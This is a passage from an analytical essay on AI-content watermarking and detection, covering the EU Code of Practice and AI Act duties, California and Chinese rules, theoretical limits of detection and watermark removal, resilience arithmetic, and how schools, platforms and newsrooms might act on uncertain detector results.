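A better reason for restricting text detection is that people may misread the results. At the 1% false positive rate that OpenAI aimed for in the tests Rijo reported, a million checks of human-written text would produce about 10,000 false positives. Many of these could reach teachers or employers who take them as proof. A negative result could also mislead them, because editing often hides the watermark.

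Excluding the public doesn't remove this risk. People who can't use an official detector may turn to a public forensic one with a higher false positive rate, and experts can also misread results. Clearer replies would help both groups. In OpenAI's interface, an image with an intact record from another company's AI generator gets the metadata result "not detected", because that field covers only OpenAI's own records. A separate field can name the other company, but someone who read only the first field could conclude that the image had no record of AI use. The European Commission's study of text marking sensibly treats whether people interpret a detector's answers correctly as part of accessibility.

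### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* helps companies comply with the marking rules in the EU's AI Act. Adherence is voluntary, and Anthropic has signed it. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, who led the drafting, use "will" for measures signatories must follow and "encouraged" for optional ones, a distinction that matters when two measures conflict.

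Sub-measure 2.1.1 requires signatories to provide a detector free of charge. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for very large volumes if the detector is costly to run. Some groups always get free access with no limit on the number of requests:

- regulators and law enforcement authorities
- the media, fact-checkers and trusted flaggers (organisations with a recognised role in reporting illegal content)
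- independent researchers, and educational and research institutions
- civil society organisations

A signatory can provide the detector as a public specification, as software or as an online service. Software that runs on the user's computer keeps files private, but the signatory cannot count or stop queries, and attackers can study the program. An online service lets the signatory count and stop queries but requires users to upload their content. An online service is safer for a watermark that depends on a secret, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer detectors for their own watermarks as online services.

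Sub-measure 2.1.2 requires that the public have access to the detector wherever people may encounter the content. The main exception is free-form text, meaning text outside a structured file such as a PDF. A signatory may limit watermark detection for such text to verified experts with a legitimate need, including members of the groups listed above. Bontcheva and colleagues justify the exception by the risk of misleading results, not by the risk of attack. The exception lasts only until more reliable methods become established, so a company that wanted to keep its text detector closed permanently for security reasons would need another justification.

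The same sub-measure lets users download a digitally signed result, which must include a hash of the content, an identifier for the detector and the time. An accused student could use it to confirm that the university had tested the exact text they handed in. The result doesn't have to include the detector's version or threshold, which a reviewer would need to tell whether a known fault had affected the result.

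### Unlimited requests and rate limits

Measure 3.3 of the Code encourages rate limits as a defence against attacks, but Sub-measure 2.1.1 requires unlimited requests for the named groups. A signatory can therefore limit the general public but not a newsroom or a university. Requiring a newsroom to apply for a higher limit would probably breach the Code unless approval removed the cap on volume. A limit on speed alone may be easier to justify, since one request every two seconds still allows 43,200 a day, enough for almost any audit.

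The exempt groups are so large that an attacker may be able to steal or borrow a member's account. Sub-measure 2.1.3 partly addresses this risk by requiring signatories to protect access to the detector where uncontrolled access could compromise the marks. A company can verify applicants, give each person separate credentials and suspend stolen accounts without capping legitimate use.

Query limits may become harder to enforce in 2027. The Code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February of that year, and one permitted method is a shared service that routes queries to each company's detector. The company may then see only the service's traffic, in which case the service would have to identify and limit individual users.

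### Immediate deletion and abuse monitoring

Sub-measure 2.1.3 also requires signatories to delete submitted content immediately after the check and forbids them from keeping a verbatim copy. They may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to ensure security and prevent abuse. This protects, for example, a reporter who needs to check a leaked photograph without leaving a copy on a company's servers.

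But it also removes the best evidence of an adaptive attack, which is a series of near-copies. A traffic log can show that an account sent 500 requests in an hour, but not whether they contained 500 photographs of a news event or 500 versions of one picture. The problem is worst for the exempt groups, because they normally send many requests, so a high volume can't serve as a warning.

A company could instead keep a hash of each file. A cryptographic hash reveals almost nothing about a picture, but it can identify only exact copies. A perceptual hash can also identify near-copies, so it reveals something about what the picture shows.

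The Code doesn't settle whether a company may keep perceptual hashes of submitted files. One clause of Sub-measure 2.1.3 allows exceptions to data minimisation where security requires them and the company has a valid legal basis. A later clause permits only "minimal data", such as traffic logs. Keeping perceptual hashes for a few hours might satisfy both clauses. It would reveal a burst of near-copies, but would miss an attacker who spread the same queries over several weeks.

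Immediate deletion also prevents a company from auditing past submissions or reproducing a reported error, unless the user has kept the file. But the Code allows users to opt in to giving feedback, so a company could ask anyone who disputes a result to let it keep the file for investigation.

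## What the law requires after release

The voluntary Code of Practice helps companies comply with Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. This article has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers providers, meaning companies that develop generative AI systems and offer them under their own name. Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way and make sure that people can detect it as AI-generated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as this is technically feasible given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

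Article 50(2) applies to those who generate content. It places no obligations on a company that only sells a forensic detector, a school that only uses one, or a platform that only hosts other people's content.

### How far the duty extends

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the four requirements. Reliability means distinguishing the provider's AI content from other content under normal conditions, and robustness means still doing so after common alterations and adversarial attacks. To satisfy the law, a mark must also be possible to check.

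The guidelines also say that providers must "continuously adapt" their marking and detection as the state of the art evolves. "State of the art" here means accepted good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. A provider therefore wouldn't have to adopt a promising watermark from a new paper, but it would struggle to justify keeping one that the rest of the industry had abandoned as broken. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

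Article 50(2) exempts systems to the extent that they perform standard editing or leave the user's material substantially unchanged. The Commission's examples of exempt output include spelling corrections, format conversions and AI translations of text. Translation erases a text watermark, but the translation tool doesn't have to add its own mark, so someone could turn marked text into unmarked text with a tool that complies with the law. Claude watermarks its translations, but the guidelines don't seem to require it.

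The guidelines treat changes to meaning, style or intent as more than standard editing. Some rewriting tools that people use to remove Claude's watermark could therefore count as generative AI systems that have to mark their own output.

### The transition for older systems

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2). Newer systems got no extension. Jarovsky (2026) pointed out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, published the day the extension ended, that violations can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower amount.

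Providers don't have to mark content generated before 2 August, and older systems could lawfully produce unmarked content until December. Much of this content will stay in circulation, so a missing mark on an older file doesn't mean someone removed it.

### The status of the Code

The Code, published on 10 June 2026, describes one way to comply. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a note by a Portuguese law firm, reports that the Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July. The AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed that assessment the next day.

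According to the European Commission, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers by 18 November. Another section, on labelling by organisations that use AI professionally, had 219 signatories, and 266 organisations had signed at least one of the two. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the provider section. The list does not include the image generator Midjourney or the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

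Under the July regulation, signing the Code of Practice gives a company no presumption of conformity with the law. The practical benefit is more predictable supervision. The law firm Reed Smith says authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and may count this in their favour when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must justify their own methods, and they can expect more requests for information. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* adds that a company must accept a whole section, so it can't adopt the rules on marking and decline those on testing. It can withdraw its signature later.

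### Binding and optional measures

The Code's rules on attacks and upkeep also mix binding measures with optional ones. Bontcheva and colleagues divide them as follows.

| Subject | Signatories will | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (3.3) | Make marks withstand ordinary processing, and assess how well they resist attacks | Limit queries, and update the threat assessment frequently |
| Testing (4.2) | Test before release and regularly thereafter, and correct substantiated shortcomings | Bring in independent experts to attack the system |
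| Records and staff (4.1, 4.3) | Keep a description of their compliance process up to date, and train the relevant staff | Reuse existing documents that cover the same points |
| Authorities (4.4) | Provide documents and access to the system on a reasoned request | Tell the authorities about useful marking technology |
| Replacing a detector (2.1.4) | Keep older marks detectable | – |
| Forensic detection (2.2) | – | Offer a forensic detector for content that has lost its marks |

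### Robustness to processing and attacks

Measure 3.3 is stricter about ordinary processing than about attacks. Signatories will ensure that their marks withstand compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, and the re-recording of sound from a loudspeaker. For attacks, they will *assess* how well marks resist copying, removal, regeneration and modification. The measure opens with a general requirement that performance hold up under attack, but only as far as technically feasible. A provider could probably still comply if it found that regenerating an image removes its watermark and documented that no available watermark does better.

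The Code's list of ordinary processing includes paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and substitution of look-alike characters, all of which researchers often study as attacks. Current text watermarks are far from able to survive all of this, since paraphrasing alone usually removes them. Without the measure's exception for what is technically infeasible, probably no provider of a text generator could comply, so for text the measure is closer to a goal than a requirement.

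Signatories choose which attacks to consider, as long as the attacks are plausible for the type of content, the mark and its use. This choice can quickly go out of date. For example, a provider that had judged watermark-removal tools unlikely in July would have been wrong by the end of August, when people were using them on Claude's text. The Code only encourages frequent updates to the threat assessment, but a provider that never updated it would have trouble meeting the binding duty to keep testing in realistic conditions.

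Signatories to the Code will measure resistance to attacks by whether the system can verify a mark's integrity, that is, detect tampering meant to misrepresent where the content came from. This measure works better for forgery than for removal, because a removed mark can't be verified. The Code largely makes up for this by also requiring the error measures used for unaltered content, which would show how many marks an attack removes.

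### Testing and correction after release

Measure 4.2 requires tests before a system goes on the market "and regularly thereafter", in conditions that represent real use. A company that builds on another company's model may rely on the other company's test results, but it remains responsible for complying.

Signatories will also correct "substantiated" shortcomings that they find or that relevant third parties report. The measure sets no deadline and doesn't explain what makes a report substantiated. Others could reproduce Lead Stories' report about Gemini's answers, so it would almost certainly have qualified if the Code had applied at the time. Google couldn't reproduce The Intercept's result, so a provider could call such a report unsubstantiated and do nothing, even though at least one of Gemini's answers was wrong.

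Anyone can complain to the authorities about a suspected violation. Under Measure 4.4, an authority that makes a reasoned request can obtain the provider's compliance documents and access to its marking and detection systems. Access is more useful because an inspector could run known samples through the detector and count the errors, whereas the documents only have to describe at a high level how the provider has implemented the Code. Under Measure 4.2, signatories will "report on" their test results, but the measure doesn't specify to whom, so the public may never see them.

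### Replacing a detector without losing old marks

A provider that withdraws a detector has to replace it with one that performs at least as well and still detects content marked earlier. If a provider stops offering its own detector without replacing it, for instance because it goes out of business, it will hand the detector to the authorities. They can then still check old content, but the public would lose its means of doing so.

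These conditions can conflict after an attack. Suppose forgers have learned a text watermark's key, and the provider introduces a new key and a detector that tests for both. Keeping the overall false positive rate (FPR) at 1% then requires a stricter threshold for each key. For the 400-token green-list passages described earlier, detection falls from about 95% to 93% for unedited text and from about 36% to 28% for text that has lost half its signal. The new detector still detects the old marks, but performs slightly worse than its predecessor at the same FPR. To make up the difference, the provider would need a stronger watermark, which would help only with new text.

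A detector that still checks for the old key would also accept forgeries made with it. A provider could report old-key results separately, with a warning that they are less trustworthy. This would keep the old marks detectable, as the Code requires.

### Why forensic detection is optional

When the drafters published the Code, they did not consider forensic detection mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements. Signatories may offer it as an addition and may restrict the results to verified experts. So once an attacker has stripped the metadata and the watermark from a file, the Code does not require signatories to provide any other way to identify it as AI-generated.

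This judgement is easy to defend for images and video, where changes too small to see have defeated many forensic detectors. It is more debatable for text. The Code requires watermarks on free-form text longer than 200 tokens while accepting that they may be less reliable there, and the best commercial forensic detectors have made very few errors on ordinary AI prose. But forensic detectors can lose accuracy when a new model appears, and they can't reliably show which company's model wrote a text, which matters because the law makes each provider responsible for its own output. Leaving forensic detectors optional seems reasonable for now, although the drafters have in effect held them to a stricter standard than text watermarks.

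### The case for and against leaving the numbers open

The Code sets no maximum error rate and no interval between tests. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their systems using internal benchmarks and industry best practices. The reliability measure calls for "low error rates" on varied marked and unmarked samples. The false positive rate in Mistral's published tests was a tenth of OpenAI's target, and the Code gives no figure that would rule out either.

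The best argument for this flexibility is that no single minimum detection rate suits every kind of content. A rate low enough for OpenAI's early watermark to meet on Romanian text, for example, would be very easy for an image watermark to meet. A fixed testing interval has a similar problem, since a yearly test would come too late after a new attack and might be unnecessary for a system whose content rarely leaves one company. Bontcheva and colleagues also want to leave room for new techniques, which rules written around today's watermarks might exclude. Detailed rules would burden small firms most, and about half of the organisations that had signed by the end of July were small, new companies.

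The provider chooses the attacks, the samples, the benchmark and the date of the next test, so two companies can both report low error rates even if one tested long, unedited passages and the other short, edited ones. The state of the art offers little protection if it means accepted practice, because every provider's watermark could be easy to remove. The guidelines say that technical feasibility is an objective standard that doesn't depend on a company's resources, so a small budget doesn't excuse a poor watermark. But an authority would need comparable results to show that a better one was feasible.

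The case for adding common reporting to the Code is stronger than the case for adding performance limits. The Code could require every provider to publish its true and false positive rates for the same content lengths, languages and alterations, and to retest after a credible report of a new attack. Regulators could then see what performance is achievable before setting a minimum.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, can endorse common benchmarks after consulting the AI Board and a task force of signatories. It will also review, at least every two years, the text that Bontcheva and colleagues drafted. The Commission can impose common rules through an implementing act only if it finds the Code inadequate, and in July it found the Code adequate. Any error limits in the near future are therefore more likely to come from benchmarks or technical standards.

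### California, China and NIST

California's AI Transparency Act was due to take effect on the same day as Article 50(2), after a 2025 amendment postponed it. It covers images, video and audio from generative systems with more than a million monthly users, but not text. The hidden mark must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. This wording on removal is stronger than the EU's, but neither sets an error limit.

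California is also more specific about some duties after release. A provider must collect users' feedback on how well its detector works and consider relevant feedback when trying to improve the detector. If a provider learns that a licensee has altered a system so that it can no longer add the required marks, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. From 2027, the 2025 amendment bars large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data that follows widely adopted standards.

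China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to provide tools for doing so. The EU Code targets removal less directly, by having signatories ban metadata tampering in their terms of use and promise not to offer or promote removal tools themselves. But the hidden label that China requires is in the file's metadata, which an ordinary upload can strip, and the measures only encourage watermarks. Platforms in China must check uploads for the label. If they find none but detect other traces of AI generation, they must warn users that the content is suspected to be AI-generated, which gives forensic detection a role that the EU Code leaves optional.

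NIST, the American standards institute, published guidance on synthetic content in November 2024. The guidance surveys watermarks, metadata and forensic detection, their weaknesses, and ways to test them. It is voluntary, so it doesn't require companies to make their marks robust or retest detectors after release.

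## What long-term resilience requires

EU law requires marks on AI-generated content to be robust only as far as technically feasible. Mathematical results from 2023 set limits on what can ever be feasible, though they rule out less in practice than the papers' titles suggest.

### The limit on forensic detection

A forensic detector can work only if human and AI content differ. Statisticians measure this difference with the total variation distance, or TV. TV is the largest gap, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human text belongs to the set and the probability that an AI text does. It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

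The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its TPR can exceed its FPR by at most TV:

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, calculated the area under the best curve that this inequality allows:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

When the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.68, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate (FPR) can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that FPR requires a TV of at least 0.89. These limits apply to every possible detector, including future ones.

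How much this matters depends on the actual TV, which Sadasivan and colleagues expect to shrink as language models improve. Nobody can measure it directly for real text, because there are too many possible texts. The researchers measured it for artificial sequences of three tokens, and estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2 after sorting the vocabulary into five groups. In both tests, larger models came closer to the text they imitated. This is weak evidence about real prose, because sorting words into five groups hides most of the differences between texts and can only lower the TV. The true TV may be much larger and need not shrink in the same way.

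A successful detector also sets a lower limit on TV. The detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained caught 99.9% of rewrites from familiar models at an FPR of about 1%, which implies a TV of at least about 0.99 for those texts. The theoretical limit is therefore not yet holding detectors back on ordinary AI prose like this. A detector's failure doesn't show that TV is small, because a better detector might still find a difference. But attackers could bring TV well below its value for ordinary output by submitting text from a model trained to imitate a particular group of writers. A watermark deliberately adds a difference, so the theoretical limit for marked text can stay close to 1.

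### What more text can and cannot restore

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound is too pessimistic when a detector can examine several samples from the same source, such as the posts of one social media account. If the samples are independent, the TV between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially as the collections grow. The number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of *A* grows in proportion to

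(1/TV²) · log(1/(1 − *A*))

Halving the TV therefore quadruples the number of samples needed.

Suppose a detector labels 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts as AI-generated, which makes it nearly useless on a single post. If an operator has 100 independent posts from each account and flags accounts with at least 52 posts labeled AI-generated, it would catch about 96% of AI accounts and wrongly flag about 1% of human ones.

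The posts of one person are not independent, however, because they share habits and subjects. If the verdicts on any two posts from an account have a correlation of ρ, then *n* posts carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a ρ of 0.1, 100 posts are worth about nine, and no number of posts is worth more than ten. The consequences are worst for people whose normal style resembles AI text. If the detector wrongly labels 60% of one person's posts, collecting 100 of them makes a false accusation almost certain.

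Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent samples, such as sentences on the same topic. The extension works well if a collection contains many separate groups. If all *n* samples belong to a single group, the number of extra samples required is (*n* − 1)ρ/TV, ignoring constants, where ρ here is their measure of dependence. When ρ is larger than TV, the requirement grows faster than the collection, so the formula no longer guarantees that collecting more text will ever be enough.

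Their experiments support the claim that more text helps detection. Detectors that were close to chance on short passages reached an AUROC of about 0.9 on longer ones. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but detectors still did better on longer passages. Giving a simple classifier two samples instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97, which looks too good. If the scores were normally distributed, a second independent sample would raise it only to about 0.81, so the way the researchers built or trained on the pairs probably accounts for some of the gain.

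According to Fortune (2025), what a detector can determine depends partly on the amount of text and on whether it is a single item or a collection gathered over time. A platform often has an account's history, but a teacher with one essay or an editor with one photograph usually can't ask for many more.

### The theorem on strong watermarks

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman et al., 2023) calls a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edited words. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions about the attacker.

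One assumption is that the attacker can judge whether an altered response is at least as good as the original. The other is that the attacker can make random changes, of which at least a share *e* preserve quality, and that a chain of such changes can lead from any good response to any other. The attacker keeps each change that preserves quality and discards the rest. After enough steps, the result is effectively a random good response. The changes don't depend on the secret key, so the detector flags the result about as often as it flags unmarked text. With α for the detector's false positive rate,

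probability of removal ≈ (1 − α)/2

The attack needs a number of changes at most proportional to *t*/*e*, where *t* is the mixing time, the number of steps before the result no longer depends on the starting text. The probability is divided by two because the simplest version of the theorem covers only starting texts of at least median quality. Under stronger assumptions, it approaches 1 − α.

The theorem gives the effort required in terms of *t* but doesn't show that *t* is small. A watermark that took a million steps to remove would still not be strong in this sense, but few people would remove it this way. The attack also preserves quality without preserving meaning. A student might accept a different essay that would earn the same grade, but someone spreading a fake quotation needs that particular quotation. Zhang and colleagues expect weak watermarks to make cheating and misinformation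 harder, but not to stop a determined attacker.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the two assumptions. The researchers altered texts in seven ways, for up to 1,000 steps, and then asked language models which of two starting texts each result came from. The models answered correctly in all 4,555 tests, so the altered texts could still be traced to their origin. The best automated judge of quality scored only 77% against human judgements, on a measure that combines missed and false approvals. Averaged across three text watermarks, the attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, but only 10% of the time when the researchers counted just the results that human reviewers found as good as the original.

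These averages understate the danger, because an attacker would not choose a method at random. With the best method for each watermark, the success rates after human review were 49%, 23% and 18%. The origin test also does not measure removal, since a text can lose its watermark and still be traceable to its source. Against one watermark, sentence-by-sentence changes removed the mark 75% of the time before quality review, but the models could still trace every text.

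Some attacks take less effort and don't follow the theorem's procedure. When Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly paraphrased 300-token passages, the TPR of a green-list watermark at 1% FPR fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Human raters scored 70% of the paraphrases highly for preserving content and 89% highly for grammar or text quality. Harel-Canada's reviewers were less satisfied, perhaps because they had to decide whether the altered text was as good as the original. Goedecke (2026) points out in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that even a relatively weak model without a watermark can do the paraphrasing. For text, the evidence supports Goedecke, at least when someone knows about the watermark and doesn't mind some loss of quality.

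*Disappearing Ink* (2025) disputes the assumption that an attacker can judge quality when the output is a computer program, because no general procedure can check whether every possible program does what a prompt asked for. The objection is correct but has limited practical importance, since an attacker needs to judge only one program and can run it. The paper also argues that obfuscation, which rewrites a program while keeping its behaviour, breaks one common family of code watermarks.

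Another limit holds without any assumption about judging quality. Some watermarks encode a secret string of bits. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves that no such scheme can both avoid false positives and survive independent changes to more than half of the bits. An attacker who flips each bit with a probability of one half produces a random string unrelated to the original. For codes with *q* possible symbols instead of two, the limit is a share of 1 − 1/*q*. The paper also constructs codes that work almost up to the limit, so quite robust watermarks remain possible in theory.

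A simple crop and resize changed about half the bits in one recent image watermark while leaving the picture visually intact. The scheme hides its bits in the image model's compressed description of the picture. *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (2026) attributes the damage to the step that recovers this description, which is very sensitive to small spatial distortions. According to the paper, a detector set to a lower false positive rate can also tolerate fewer changed bits. Watermarks that store their signal elsewhere may do better.

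Theory can also help defenders. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) constructs an image watermark with a hidden part that neither marked samples nor the detector's replies to batches of queries reveal. The proof allows the mark to disappear once a change to the image exceeds a certain size, so it doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues. It addresses attackers who learn from the detector, rather than those who regenerate the whole image.

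### Measuring resilience

If no detector can stay unbroken, a more useful definition of resilience combines the cost of an effective attack, the speed of recovery and the harm that errors do in the meantime. The first two determine how much of the time a detector is impaired. If an effective attack appears every *T* days, the operator finds it after *F* days and repairs the detector after another *R* days, then

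share of time impaired = (*F* + *R*) / *T*

as long as each repair is complete before the next attack begins. With an attack every 60 days, 20 days to find it and 10 more to repair the detector, the detector is impaired half the time.

| | Days between attacks | Days to find | Further days to repair | Time impaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Repair takes half as long | 60 | 20 | 5 | 42% |
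| Discovery takes half as long | 60 | 10 | 10 | 33% |
| Attacks take twice as long to develop | 120 | 20 | 10 | 25% |

In this example, better monitoring helps more than faster retraining because discovery takes up most of the delay. Making attacks more expensive helps most if it does double the time between them. Attacks don't arrive on a schedule, however. If they come at random at the same average rate and each still takes 30 days to find and repair, some will overlap, and the detector will be impaired about 39% of the time.

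The time a detector spends impaired doesn't measure how severe the impairment is. Suppose an attack works for half of each cycle and lowers the TPR from 90% to 30% for those who use it. If everyone with AI content uses it, the TPR averages 60% over the whole cycle. If only a fifth do, the TPR falls to 78% during the attack and averages 84%. But those who use the attack may be the people the operator most wants to catch.

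For 20 of every 60 days, the detector is impaired and the operator doesn't know it. The operator can't follow a rule such as "don't penalise anyone while the detector is impaired" during those days, so the normal rules for acting on a result have to be safe even when the detector has failed.

### Why layers can fail together

Combining detection layers helps much less when one attack can defeat them all. Suppose signed metadata, a watermark and a forensic detector each miss 20% of AI-generated images. If the misses are independent, only 0.8% of images get past all three. But if people regenerate 10% of the images with another model in a way that defeats every layer, 10.7% get past all three, and adding more layers with the same weakness cannot bring that below 10%.

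Image detectors provide some evidence of such shared weaknesses. Succinct Labs' *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* tested commercial detectors on AI-generated images before and after a combination of ordinary photo edits. The best three detected 98%, 90% and 90% of the images before editing, and 36%, 11% and 13% after. Even if no two of them caught the same edited image, together they would catch at most 60%, so at least 40% would evade all three. The company favours cryptographic records of origin over detection, and it edited only the AI images, so the test doesn't show how many edited photographs the detectors would wrongly flag. The drop is still large enough to show that detectors from different vendors aren't independent checks.

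A provider can add a different kind of layer by storing its model's outputs and searching them for a match. This covers text that has lost its watermark, but in tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, repeated paraphrasing reduced such a system's accuracy from 100% to below 60%. The system could also wrongly identify a person's writing as AI-generated. If someone has the model paraphrase a person's essay, the original essay will match the stored paraphrase. Storing users' conversations also creates a serious privacy risk.

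### Generators that leave no mark

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and because users control the software, they can switch off its watermark or choose a model that never had one. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* predicts that companies outside the EU's jurisdiction will also keep offering unmarked text. Succinct Labs argues that one effective generator without a watermark is enough to defeat watermarking as a defence, because a malicious user can choose it.

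This argument is strongest for deliberate deception. Suppose that generators that mark their images produce 80% of all AI images, and that 90% of the marks survive. A detector that looks for these marks would then recognise 72% of all AI images. Among images made to deceive, the figure could be close to zero, since the people who make them have the most reason to pick a generator that doesn't mark its images. The share of all AI content that a detector recognises is therefore a poor guide to how well it protects against fraud.

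Forensic detectors are the main technical means of identifying content from open-weight models. A detector's developer can download a new model on the day it appears and generate as many training samples as needed. But users can also modify the model, and the developer will not have samples from every private version.

### A study of academic integrity

These problems are especially hard for schools, because many allow students to edit with AI but not to have it write for them. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (August 2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. For each abstract, a language model produced one revision without the article, one revision with the article as context, and one new abstract from the article alone. A commercial "humanizer" then rewrote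 all the versions.

| Share flagged | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| AI revision of a recent abstract | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New AI abstract from a recent article | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All AI versions of recent abstracts, after the humanizer | 3.4% | 3.9% |

Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older abstracts, which is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 1%. The flags on recent originals may be correct, since the writers could have used AI, but the rates varied widely by field. Pangram flagged 2% of recent originals in chemistry and 27% in theology. After the humanizer rewrote the AI versions, the two detectors together caught at most about 7% of them, so checking with the other detector would have helped very little.

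In a hypothetical school, 300 students use AI for permitted editing, 100 submit undisguised AI essays and 50 submit disguised ones. At Pangram's rates for recent abstracts, the detector flags about 240 of the students who used AI for editing, 97 of those who submitted undisguised essays and two of those who submitted disguised ones. About 71% of the flagged students followed the rules.

The real figure for permitted editing is probably lower. The "light" revisions went beyond correcting grammar, because the model was prompted to improve the prose and make it sound more human. A school that forbids such rewriting would count those flags as correct. The study also used abstracts instead of student essays, tried only one humanizer and didn't check whether the disguised text kept its scientific meaning. Even so, it is good evidence that a high score can't show whether a student had help with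 wording or did none of the work.

*From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) also concludes that treating AI use as detectable misconduct is fragile. It relies partly on a test of 14 older tools, all less than 80% accurate, and those results are a poor guide to the best current detectors. The conclusion is still sound, because better accuracy on unaltered text would not solve the problems of permitted editing and disguise.

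### Acting on a result that may be wrong

Whether to act on a flag depends on how likely it is to be right and on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is correct, *B* the benefit of acting on a correct flag and *C* the harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting does more good than harm when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If failing an innocent student is 20 times as bad as catching a guilty one is good, *p* has to exceed 95%. Needlessly asking a student for drafts does much less harm. If it is half as bad as a justified request is good, *p* only has to exceed 33%. In the earlier example of 10,000 documents, evasion reduced the share of correct flags from 91% to 77%. Both figures are high enough to justify asking for drafts but too low to justify automatic failure. A school that uses flags only to start a conversation can therefore keep the same rule while a detector is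 impaired.

Karr and colleagues recommend that schools, if they use a detector at all, consider its result alongside drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the student's own explanation. The other evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the wording of the final text, but an honest student may not have kept drafts, and drafts could be faked. Appeals should go to someone who did not make the original decision, and any penalty should wait for the outcome.

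Even a correctly detected watermark can't show who did the thinking behind a text. CEPA gives the example of an analyst who does a week of research in a second language and then asks AI to make the prose sound natural. The model may choose every word, but an employer or publisher who treats the watermark as proof of cheating would be wrong about this analyst.

Platforms make too many decisions to interview every author, so they need actions that are easy to reverse. A label could state that a file carries a particular company's AI mark, without calling the content false. Platforms could send a post to a reviewer or delay its promotion based on a forensic score alone, but remove it only when other evidence supports removal. The person who posted the content should be able to submit the original file.

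Newsrooms can usually investigate each item individually. Before publishing a claim about a picture, an editor can look for the original file, the photographer, other images of the event and details that match the location. This evidence would have been a safer basis for The Intercept's first story about the White House picture.

### Missing marks and false confidence

None of these institutions should treat a missing mark as evidence of human origin. EFF, a digital rights organisation, notes that most images on the internet have neither a watermark nor authenticity metadata. Suppose an editor thinks there is a 50% chance that a picture is AI-generated, and that 30% of AI-generated pictures of this kind carry a detectable mark. Finding no mark lowers the chance only to 41%. If the suspected hoaxer would have chosen an unmarked generator, the chance stays at 50%.

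Some critics argue that marks do more harm than good because people will draw the wrong conclusion regardless. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The False Positives of AI Watermarking* (2023) warned that watermarking laws could increase trust in deepfakes without a mark. *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* (Ziv, 2026) makes a similar argument about false confidence in content marked as genuine.

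A simple calculation shows when the argument about unmarked fakes would succeed. Suppose that viewers believe a share *b* of fake images when no marks exist. Once marks exist, a share *c* of the fakes carry one and nobody believes those, but viewers believe a larger share *b*′ of the rest. Marks then increase the number of successful deceptions only if

*b*′ / *b* > 1 / (1 − *c*)

If 70% of deceptive images carry a readable mark, trust in unmarked fakes would have to more than triple before marks did net harm. If only 10% do, a rise of about 11% would be enough. The critics' argument is therefore weak for careless hoaxes, which often keep their marks, and much stronger for organised deception using generators that don't mark their output.

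Imperfect signals are easier to defend when nobody uses them to judge individuals. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used detectors to study a large collection of applications. The detectors' "AI" labels had very low false positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT. The researchers could not measure how many AI essays the detectors missed, so their findings apply only to detectable AI use, but the study can still reveal patterns across many applicants without accusing any of them. One detector's false positive rate rose by an order of magnitude when the researchers counted "mixed" labels as AI use and accepted less confident results, so even a study of this type depends on the choice of label.

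The risk of false confidence also depends on how a tool words its results. "No Google AI watermark found" describes the check accurately, but "no AI detected" may lead people to believe that the picture is real. A green tick beside a signed photograph can mislead people in the same way.
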